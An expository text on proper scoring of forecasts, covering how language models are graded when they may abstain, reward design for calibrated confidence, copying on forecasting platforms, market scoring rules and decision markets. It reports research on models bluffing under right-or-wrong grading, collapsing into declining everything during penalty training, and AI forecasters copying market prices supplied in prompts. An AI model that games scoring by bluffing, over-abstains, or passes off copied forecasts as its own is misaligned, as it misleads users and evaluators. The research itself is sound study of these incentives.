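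Drucker also studied a forecaster who watches a series of wet and dry days and must predict, just once, what share of the next days will be wet. She chooses when to predict and how many days the prediction covers. For a series of 2^k days, her method is as follows:

1. She picks a window length at random from 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to half the series.
2. She divides the series into blocks of twice that length and picks one block at random.
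3. She watches the first half of the block and predicts that the second half will have the same share of wet days.

The table shows her expected squared error for four series of eight days, where W is wet and D is dry:

| Weather | Window of 4 days | Window of 2 days | Window of 1 day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WWWWDDDD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| WWDDWWDD | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| WDWDWDWD | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
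| WWDWDDWD | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1/3 |

Weather that is harder to predict at one window length must be easier to predict at others. We can see why by picking a day at random and tracking the share of wet days in smaller and smaller blocks around it, from the whole series to the half that contains the day, then the quarter, and so on down to the day itself. Each halving moves this share up or down by half the difference between the two halves' shares. The moves average zero at every stage, so their expected squares add up to the variance of a single day's weather. If a share μ of all days is wet, this variance is μ(1 − μ), which is at most 1/4.

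The forecaster picks one of the k halvings at random, so the expected square of the move is at most 1/(4k). Her error is twice the move, so her expected squared error is at most 1/k. Drucker's version of the argument gives a bound of 4/k. Qiao and Valiant (2019) prove the sharper 1/k bound by induction in *A Theory of Selective Prediction*.

The error shrinks very slowly as the series gets longer. With about a million days, the forecaster can guarantee only a typical error of 22 percentage points, and reducing this to 10 points would take 2^100 days. Qiao and Valiant prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, because some series vary a lot on every timescale. They also show that the forecaster needs to choose both when she predicts and how long a window her prediction covers. If she always predicts at the same time, or always uses the same window length, her expected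 squared error is at least 1/64 on some series, however long the series is. The same is true if she chooses the time but her prediction must cover all the remaining days.

One accurate forecast about a period that the forecaster chose herself is therefore weak evidence that she knows anything. This method predicts that the last period will repeat itself. Using that same prediction as the benchmark for a relative score would expose the method, because its score would always be zero.

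An organiser could also restrict the dates on which the forecaster may predict. Liu and Qiao (2025) show in *Online Prediction with Limited Selectivity* that her error can still shrink towards zero as the number of dates grows if the dates are evenly spaced, such as one every 30 days, but not if each gap is twice as long as the one before. With doubling gaps, any period she chooses lies largely within a single gap, and what she saw before that gap may give her no information about the weather in it.

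## Scoring a model that may decline to answer

A language model that may reply "I don't know" also chooses its questions, and the scoring determines how often declining is the better choice. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and declining earns zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that declining is never the best reply under this scoring, whatever the model's beliefs, because some answer always has a positive chance of being right.

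Of the ten well-known tests they examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even its instructions could award 3 or 4 points out of 10 for "I don't know" and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score if a wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
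| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |

o4-mini beat GPT-5-mini on the usual measure, the share of right answers, only because GPT-5-mini declined to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

### A price for wrong answers

The remedy is to charge for errors. The tester picks a threshold t and gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

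p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. Answering with 60% confidence then loses 0.6 points on average, and answering with 80% confidence gains 0.2. The policy of answering only above the threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a classifier should reject a case.

The tester can also give 1 point for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for an error, or 1 − t, 0 and −t respectively. These are the same scheme on different scales.

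The right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the user, so the model has to be given it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, proposed stating the threshold and the penalty in the question itself. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that the preprint mismatched the two. The preprint paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 points, but with that penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever confidence is above 67%.

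### From thresholds to probabilities

A refusal tells the user only that the model's confidence is below one threshold. Suppose the model instead gives an answer together with a probability r that it is right. The tester then draws a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and counts the answer only if r is higher. On the scale that pays 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, the average over all thresholds is r − r²/2 if the answer is right and −r²/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these gives

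2r − r² = 1 − (1 − r)² and −r² = (1 − r²) − 1.

The first is the Brier score for a right answer. The second is the Brier score for a wrong answer minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which report is best. So the Brier score is a mixture of threshold schemes with equal weight on every threshold.

This gives another proof that honesty is optimal, because an honest report leads to the right decision at every threshold. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model reports 80%, it answers at thresholds between 60% and 80%, where it should decline. The doubled losses add up to 0.04, the squared difference between the two probabilities.

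Moon cites a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish for the general result that proper scores for yes-or-no events are mixtures of this kind. These scores differ only in the weight they give each threshold. That weight equals how sharply the convex curve from the first section bends at the threshold. The log score, for example, gives a threshold of 95% about five times the weight of a threshold of 50%. A tester who knows how much errors harm different users can choose the weights to match.

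### Risk and coverage

Studies of selective prediction usually report coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that picks the answer and one that decides whether to give it. The second function usually compares a confidence score with a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage and usually risk too, and plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

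Suppose a model has calibrated confidence in its answers to 100 questions: 95% on 20 of them, 80% on 30 and 40% on the other 50.

| Questions it answers | Coverage | Selective risk | Average score at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Those at 95% | 20% | 5% | 0.16 |
| Those at 95% and 80% | 50% | 14% | 0.22 |
| All | 100% | 37% | −0.48 |

Chow's rule picks the third row. A developer who is allowed to choose the coverage and publish only the risk would pick the second row, or have the model answer only the easiest question. Ranking forecasters by their average score on questions they chose has the same flaw.

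An extreme case turned up by accident in Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* With a threshold of 85%, one of their methods released 2 answers to 2,000 questions. Both were right, so its risk was 0%. Another method answered 20.9% of the questions with a risk of 11.3%. The first looks better on risk alone, but the score per question is

coverage × (1 − risk − threshold)

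on the scale that pays 1 − t for a right answer, and by that measure the second method did about 50 times as well. On another set of 500 questions, the first method released a single answer, which was wrong, for a risk of 100%.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better. This removes the choice of cut-off only if the curve runs to full coverage, so the model has to supply an answer and a confidence for every question, including those it would otherwise decline. The confidences affect the area only through how they rank the answers, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged, although a user who applied a 75% threshold to the halved numbers would never see an answer. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, note that the largest class probability is the optimal score for deciding what to reject if the probabilities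 are calibrated. They add that calibration is hard to achieve for open-ended tasks such as captioning images, where the number of possible answers is unlimited and several may be correct.

Calibration error can't replace these measures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has zero calibration error.

### Bluffing under a scheme that punishes it

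If a model bluffs under right-or-wrong grading, the scoring scheme is at fault, and the tester can find the flaw with simple arithmetic. But a model that bluffs under a stated threshold loses points. It may be overestimating its chances of being right, or it may not be applying the rule at all, and changing the formula fixes neither problem. People can fail in the same way. Students in the experiment by Danz and colleagues gave false reports under a lottery that rewarded honesty.

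Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) with stated thresholds. All four declined more often as the threshold rose. Stating a one-point penalty for errors raised GPT-5's average score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

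They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. This cut GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42 under right-or-wrong grading, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.30 with the one-point penalty stated. A developer who follows the usual rankings would therefore reject a safeguard that raises the score under a sound scheme.

Moon tested compliance in more detail on smaller open models. The main set consisted of twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model), taken from three stages in the training of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, which have 3 to 8 billion parameters. The questions were 1,000 short factual ones from two public collections, TriviaQA and PopQA. Each prompt told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and gave the credit for abstaining. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding a line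 that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The models abstained on more than half the questions even when the prompt contained the line and no rule, so the 91% doesn't by itself show that they were being careful.

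Abstention had little room to rise from 93%. However, abstention rates also changed by at most 3.4 points in four other models, which abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line. The results may not carry over to the largest models, since those tested by Kalai and colleagues did respond to the threshold.

One of Moon's consistency checks doesn't require knowing the model's beliefs. If the model's probability of being right doesn't depend on the threshold, a question that it declines at 50% can't become worth answering at 90%. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this condition on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, averaging 13.5%. With the line, they were nearly consistent, so they could have been following the rule but assigning almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. The test of an outside threshold below shows that such estimates would be far too low.

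In another test, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it exactly scores 1, the twelve checkpoints averaged 0.037. Some partly relied on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated chance, so the test doesn't fully isolate the failure. When the prompt left out the question and the answer, the average rose to 0.182. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, reached 0.46 with the answer shown, but its abstention on ordinary questions still moved by only 3.4 points. Applying a threshold to a stated probability is evidently a different skill from applying it to one's own uncertainty.

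### Applying the threshold outside the model

A program can apply the rule instead. In Moon's version, the model always answers and then judges in a fresh chat whether its answer is true. The program reads the probability that the model gives to "true", corrects it using questions with known answers, and releases the answer only if the result exceeds the threshold. These are the averages for the twelve checkpoints, where the gain is measured on the scale that pays t for abstaining:

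| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, outside threshold | Gain over always abstaining, "I abstain" line | Gain over always abstaining, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

At the 50% threshold, 71% of the answers that the program released were right, so the models had been declining many questions when answering would have improved their scores. The advantage at the 75% threshold is too small to distinguish from chance.

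Raising the threshold can no longer increase coverage, but the quality of the decisions depends on the correction. These figures come from corrections fitted to questions from the same collections. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, whose questions were harder for these models, the program released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and did worse than always abstaining. The results also depend on how many known answers are used to fit the correction. For OLMo 3 at the same threshold, a correction fitted on 100 questions lost points, while one fitted on 200 gained some.

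Terven and colleagues improved on this filter by training a separate copy of the model, Qwen3-14B, to judge the answers. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, coverage on TriviaQA rose from 20.2% to 30.9% and the share of wrong answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second collection, NQ-Open, the trained judge also beat the filter on average but scored slightly lower than always abstaining would have.

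### Training a model to follow the threshold

Developers can use the threshold score as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces several replies to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this with a random threshold stated in each training question. The trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold.

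The cause may have been a standard step in the training method. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the usual algorithm takes each reply's reward, subtracts the average for its group of replies, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that four of eight replies are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 50%, the rewards are 1 and −1. At 90%, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. After both steps, the rewards are +1 and −1 in either case, so the size of the penalty makes no difference. It matters only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and those were rare.

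He and colleagues dropped the division. That let the huge penalties at high thresholds dominate the training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at those thresholds, which doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than declining. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target but is still overconfident at the highest one, where 90% of its answers should have been right.

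Their stated goal, that the share of answers that are right should be at least the target, is also weaker than Chow's rule. In the example with 100 questions, a model with a target of 85% could answer the 20 questions at 95% and the 30 at 80%, and get 86% of them right. It would meet the goal, though under Chow's rule it should have declined the 30 questions at 80%.

Terven and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B directly, in twelve runs, and found no consistent gain from any of the changes they compared. Raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 points in models whose reward depended on the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points in models whose reward ignored it, so the modest response to the prompt can't be attributed to the reward. They had already left out the division by the standard deviation, but their reward was always 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one.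 If all eight replies are answers, raising the threshold t lowers every reward equally, and subtracting the average removes the change. A study by He and colleagues found that using this version of the reward from the start made it harder for a model to learn when to abstain, which may explain part of the difference.

Moon tried supervised training instead, using examples that showed OLMo 3 when to answer at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't seen in training, although it should answer more questions when the threshold is lower. Training on four thresholds largely fixed the order. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both versions answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5% or less.

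### Collapse into silence

Training with a penalty can also produce a model that declines everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analyse how this happens in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a model answers nearly every question and gets fewer right than the threshold requires. Answering then loses points on average, so training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, even on questions it could get right. Once it rarely answers, it earns few of the rewards that could teach it to answer those questions. If it answers with probability s, the training signal is proportional to s(1 − s), which is about 25 times weaker at 1% than at 50%.

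Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, which should pull the trained model back towards it. Che and colleagues show that this pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so the training curve looks like steady improvement.

The proof covers simplified models in which all questions share one limited measure of confidence. A model that could adjust each question separately wouldn't collapse. The evidence for real language models is experimental. Training made a model with 1.5 billion parameters stop answering questions that it could still solve within ten steps. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also started answering again late in training, as the theory predicts.

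They found the problem with the standard deviation here too. If seven of eight replies decline and one answers, the adjusted reward for the answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. The model in effect learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, although a penalty of 4.5 points is meant to set that threshold at 82%.

### Rewarding an honest confidence report

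Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model always answer and state its confidence, train the confidence with a proper score, and apply the threshold only when people use the model. Every reply then contains a report that training can correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had proposed a reward of this kind: one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right and the model reports q, the expected reward is

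p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model reports q = p. It then equals p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so a single reward encourages both accuracy and honesty.

A right answer has to earn enough points that the model does better by giving its best answer than one it knows is wrong. If a right answer earned only half a point, the expected reward with an honest report would be p² − p/2, which is negative for any p between 0 and 50%. A model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would do better to give an answer it knew was wrong and report 0%, which would earn zero. The log score has this problem even with a full point, whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance. Giving more points for right answers doesn't remove the problem entirely, because the log score is unbounded.

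Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The "new tasks" columns average six other sets of questions:

| Reward | Right answers | Calibration error | Right answers, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
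| Right or wrong, minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

This model's confidence partly distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If we pick one of each at random, the right one has the higher confidence 69% of the time. A model that reported 62% every time could also get a low calibration error, but it would get 50% on this comparison. On new tasks the calibration error of 0.21 is still large, so a user who applied a 75% threshold there could be badly misled. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the same combined reward and also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning.

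Training can still fail to teach a model to report useful confidences. When Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of corrected confidences, two of the three resulting versions reported 29% for about 99% of their answers. With a 75% confidence threshold for answering, those two versions would answer almost no questions. The same procedure worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Its reported confidence varied with the question, and at the 75% threshold it scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

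## Deciding whether forecasters may see each other's reports

A forecaster who reads others' reports before giving her own may learn from them and forecast better. But she can also earn a good score just by repeating them, and if she expects to report again, she may gain by misleading the people who read hers. An organiser has to decide when to disclose the reports and which ones to pay for.

### What a copier earns

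Someone who knows nothing about a question can report the crowd's average forecast and receive the crowd's Brier score. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, judged that a newcomer could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by doing this on every question. At least one of the top ten forecasters at the time had been less accurate per question than the crowd.

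A relative score doesn't fully solve this because, as under weighted-score wagering, someone who reports the average is sure to gain whenever the others disagree. For example, if four people report 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, a copier who reports 70% beats their average Brier score by 0.025 whether or not the event happens. Under Metaculus's Peer score, which uses logarithms, she gains 2.6 points if it happens and 17.6 if it doesn't. The same fix works here. If the organiser subtracts the score of the average forecast, the copier gets exactly zero.

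Copying also makes the crowd slower to react to news, because people who copy a forecast often don't return to update it. If six copiers stay at 40% while four informed forecasters move to 90%, the average rises only to 60%.

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a period after a question opens. When a reader objected that copying would still earn a high score on one of its leaderboards, Metaculus agreed but said the hidden periods help "somewhat". They provide limited help if the score is an average over time. If a question stays open for 100 days and the crowd is hidden for the first ten, a copier who joins on day 11 can still get about 90% of the crowd's points. Metaculus has considered a leaderboard that counts only each person's last forecast before the hidden period ends, which would give no points for copying the crowd or for responding well to later news.

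### AI forecasters and market prices

Hiding the crowd's forecast works only if forecasters can't find a similar one elsewhere. For ForecastBench's market questions, the prompts on the main leaderboard include the market's forecast from about ten days earlier. Bastani and colleagues found that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and typically differed by half a percentage point. A second leaderboard leaves the market forecasts out, but a model that can search the web could look them up.

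On the Brier Index, where always reporting 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own models had a median score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price lowered the median score.

Dominus also compared 527 entrants with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison was demanding because this price was ten days newer than the one in the prompts. The two entrants that came closest to beating it were the superforecasters, who had also seen the older price, and a system from Cassi AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that Cassi's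 system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

Dominus points out that a forecast close to the market price may still come from independent work. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says nobody has checked whether the leading systems forecast independently. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The system did no better than the market.

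A more informative check is whether blending a system's forecasts with the market price improves on the price alone. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AIA Forecaster* on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but the blend was more accurate than the market alone. The system therefore added something the price lacked, since blending the price with a copy of itself would have changed nothing.

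Developers can also produce imitation by accident if they tune a system to agree with the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses, describes an automated search that optimised a GPT-4.1 prompt in this way. The optimised prompt averaged 2.76 points per question in a live tournament, compared with 4.71 for the original.

### Paying for the improvement

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a scheme in which copying earns nothing. In a market scoring rule, the organiser publishes a starting forecast and people change it one after another. Each person receives the score of her own report minus the score of the report before it. Here is an example with the Brier score and a starting forecast of 50%:

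| | Report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | +0.09 | −0.11 |
| Second forecaster | 80% | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Third forecaster | 70% | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| Total | | +0.16 | −0.24 |

Every report between the first and the last enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. With k reports r₁ to rₖ, a starting forecast r₀ and an outcome x, the organiser pays

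[S(r₁, x) − S(r₀, x)] + [S(r₂, x) − S(r₁, x)] + … + [S(rₖ, x) − S(rₖ₋₁, x)] = S(rₖ, x) − S(r₀, x).

In the example this is 0.91 − 0.75 = 0.16 if the event happens. However many people take part, the organiser can't lose more than 0.25, the gap between a perfect score and the score of the starting forecast. If she uses the log score multiplied by b and gives n outcomes equal probabilities at the start, her largest possible loss is b·ln n, which is $69 for a yes-or-no question with b = $100. Splitting one change into several steps under different names doesn't raise the total payment, because the intermediate scores cancel in the same way.

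Honesty is optimal for anyone who reports only once because, as with other relative scores, she can't influence the score subtracted from hers. If the last report was q and, after taking it into account, she believes p, her expected Brier payment for reporting r is

(q − p)² − (r − p)².

This is highest at r = p. A copier reports r = q and gets zero.

Forecasters can lose money here, so the organiser has to collect deposits, and a forecaster with little money may have to stop short of her belief. Someone who believes 90% and finds the forecast at 50% risks losing 0.56 by moving it to 90%. If she can afford to lose only 0.24, she has to stop at 70%, and the next person can't tell whether she believed 70% or ran out of money. Fortnow and Sami (2018), in *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules*, show that the problem is worse with three or more outcomes. Under any smooth rule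 that meets a mild condition, a forecaster on a budget will sometimes move the probabilities in a direction other than towards her belief. They propose a modified rule under which she deposits her budget and does best by reporting both her budget and her belief truthfully.

### Misleading the next forecaster

The proof fails for someone who will report again. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) study the simplest case, in which Alice reports, then Bob, then Alice again. In one of their examples, each privately sees the result of one fair coin flip, and they forecast whether both coins landed heads. The starting forecast is 25%.

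Suppose Alice has tails, so she knows the answer is no. If she reveals this by moving the forecast to 0%, she earns 0.0625 under the Brier score. If she instead moves it to 50%, as she would with heads, she loses 0.1875 at first. But if Bob trusts her and has heads, he moves the forecast to 100%, and she earns 1 point by moving it back to 0%. Bob has heads half the time, so bluffing earns her 0.3125 on average, five times as much as reporting honestly.

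Bob won't trust Alice for long if he knows she has this incentive. Chen and colleagues solve a version with the log score in which Alice must either be honest or act as if she had heads. With fair coins, she bluffs a third of the time when she has tails. This makes a first report of 50% less convincing, so if Bob has heads, he raises the forecast only to 75%. When Bob is that suspicious, Alice earns the same by bluffing as by being honest.

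Her second report is still honest because it is her last, so the final forecast is correct. But anyone who acted on an earlier forecast may have been misled. Chen and colleagues prove that when trading has no fixed end and people hold independent pieces of information, as with the coins, no equilibrium reveals all of that information within a finite number of trades.

A trader can also mislead other traders by spreading false information outside the market. Sempere and Lawsen describe a 2017 poll by an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a bet on the senator fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A political scientist who looked into the firm thought its main motive was probably to fool the press, but anyone who knew the poll was fake could have profited. A more common problem is that forecasters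 withhold information. One leading Metaculus forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with prizes, after realising that sharing brought no benefit.

### Substitutes and complements

Whether Alice gains by hiding her information depends on whether it is a substitute for Bob's or a complement to it. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. In an example from *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017), a barometer reading and a look at the clouds are substitutes for someone forecasting rain. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close together, and a forecaster needs both numbers to tell whether they are.

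The coins are complements. For a case of substitutes, suppose that a batch of products is equally likely to be good or bad, and that Alice and Bob each run a separate test that is right 80% of the time. The table shows Alice's expected total from both of her reports, assuming that Bob trusts a first report that looks informative:

| Alice's first report | Two tests (substitutes) | Two coins, Alice has tails (complements) |
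|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.090 | 0.0625 |
| Leaves the forecast unchanged | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| Pretends to have seen the opposite | −0.075 | 0.3125 |

In both cases, Alice's last report reflects everything the two of them know, so their expected profits add up to a fixed amount, and Alice wants to leave Bob as little of it as possible. If their information is substitutable, she reveals hers at once, because his then adds less. If it is complementary, her honest report would make his information more valuable, so she keeps quiet or lies.

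Chen and Waggoner generalize this. Under strict versions of the two definitions, and if different information always leads to different forecasts, traders with substitutes reveal what they know as early as possible in every equilibrium, while traders with complements wait as long as possible.

Chen and colleagues had similarly proved that, under the log score, reporting honestly and early is the only equilibrium if people's observations are independent once the truth is known, as when customers each find out whether their own copy of a product breaks. It is not an equilibrium if the observations are independent before the truth is known and jointly determine the outcome, as when voters each know only their own vote. An organiser should therefore worry more about bluffing when each participant controls or knows one part of the result.

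She can't usually fix this by choosing another scoring rule. Whether information is substitutable depends partly on the rule, but Chen and Waggoner find that no rule makes some information substitutable. Chen and colleagues suggest paying less for later reports, and prove that the forecast then approaches the fully informed one exponentially fast. In the two-coin example, multiplying the payment for Alice's second report by anything below one half makes honesty the best of the three options in the table. But this discounting also gives people who learn something late less reason to report it.

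### Sealed, open or delayed

In the example with two tests, suppose both results are good. If Alice and Bob submit sealed reports, each says 80%. The average is 80%, although the two results together imply 94%. An organiser who knows that the tests were separate can calculate the 94% herself. If Bob reads Alice's report first, he can combine the results and report 94%. But if Bob ran no test and copied her 80%, an organiser who treats the two reports as independent evidence will arrive at 94% when the right answer is 80%.

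| Disclosure and payment | What the organiser gets | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed reports | Separate opinions and the extent of disagreement | Copying from outside sources |
| Open reports, each person receives her own score | Forecasts that draw on earlier ones | Copying |
| Open reports, each person receives the improvement | One combined forecast | Delay and bluffing by people who report more than once |
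| Disclosure after a sealed round, only sealed reports count | Separate opinions, then a public forecast | Neglect of later news |
| Disclosure after a sealed round, later reports count too | Separate opinions, then updates | Copying under an absolute score, or misleading sealed reports under a relative one |

The last row involves a trade-off. If the organiser uses absolute scores after disclosure, nobody gains by misleading the others, but copiers do well. Relative scores give copiers little or nothing, but they let forecasters gain from other people's mistakes, and so give them a reason to cause those mistakes.

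Sealed reports are the better choice when the organiser wants to know who is accurate or how much people disagree, and can combine the answers herself. A market scoring rule suits an organiser who needs one up-to-date number and has a fixed budget, particularly if most participants will report only once. She can also run a sealed round, then open a market that starts from the average. Someone who takes part in both could still use the sealed report to mislead the market. The sealed round should therefore carry much larger payments to make big lies unprofitable, although small lies would still cost the forecaster little.

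## Scoring forecasts that influence what happens

Organisers often ask for forecasts to help them make a decision, and that decision determines which forecasts they can check. When Savage's geologist talked the company out of drilling, nobody found out whether there was oil. An expert who understands this can use her reports to steer the decision towards whichever option pays her most.

### Understating the better project

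Suppose a company can fund only one of two projects. An expert believes that project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 20% chance. The company asks her for both probabilities, funds the project with the higher one, and pays her the Brier score on that project alone:

| Her reports | The company funds | Chance of success | Her expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 60%, B 20% (honest) | A | 60% | 0.76 |
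| A 10%, B 20% | B | 20% | 0.84 |

Her lie about A costs her nothing, because the company never tests it. She prefers B because its result is easier to predict.

Hanson, who devised the market scoring rule, also proposed decision markets, which have a similar flaw. In a decision market, a company opens a market for each possible action, takes the action with the best forecast, and cancels all bets on the others. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, give an example in which the market forecasts are a 67% chance of profit for solar energy and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 33% chance. If she reports this, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and she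 expects to earn 0.11 under the Brier score for correcting the solar forecast.

### Giving every action a chance

*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) shows which scoring rules are proper for each way of making the decision. If the company gives every action a positive probability whatever the expert reports, a strictly proper rule exists. None exists if, without changing the decision, she can change her forecast for an action the company is certain not to take. She can always do this when the company takes the action with the highest forecast. Some cases in between remain open for a single expert. For markets, *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, proves that every action must have a positive probability.

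The simplest strictly proper scheme divides the expert's score by the probability with which the company chose the action. Let d be the probability of funding A, and let S(A) and S(B) be her expected Brier scores on the two forecasts. Her expected payment is

d × S(A)/d + (1 − d) × S(B)/(1 − d) = S(A) + S(B).

The probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them. If the company funds the project with the higher report 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, she averages 0.76 + 0.84 = 1.60 by reporting honestly and 1.35 by understating A. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If every question has some chance of being marked, and rarely marked questions count for more, students have no reason to neglect any question.

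Randomising without these weights can still reward misreporting in a market. Chen and Kash describe a rule that funds each project with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, paired with a score that is strictly proper for a single expert. A trader who agrees with market forecasts of 80% and 70% for two projects does best to change both to 75%, so the company can't tell which project is better.

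The weights are expensive. If the company pays $1 times the Brier score before weighting, the two projects give these results:

| Chance of funding the worse project | Overall chance of success | Largest possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | $10 |
| 1% | 59.6% | $100 |
| 0.1% | 59.96% | $1,000 |

The honest expert expects $1.60 in every row, but the company needs enough money for the worst case. With a budget of $50, it has to give each project at least about a 2% chance. Large, rare payments also make the expert's attitude to risk matter more.

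The expert must also believe that the company will sometimes act against her advice, which is harder to achieve because the company has every reason to fund A once it has read her forecasts. Chen and colleagues call the promise to randomise "simply not credible" for a manager who would rather hire the faster of two developers. In Savage's example of surgery, even a small chance of deliberately choosing the worse option may be unacceptable. The company doesn't have to announce the exact probabilities beforehand, as long as experts believe that each action has some chance of being chosen and that the company will weight the scores correctly.

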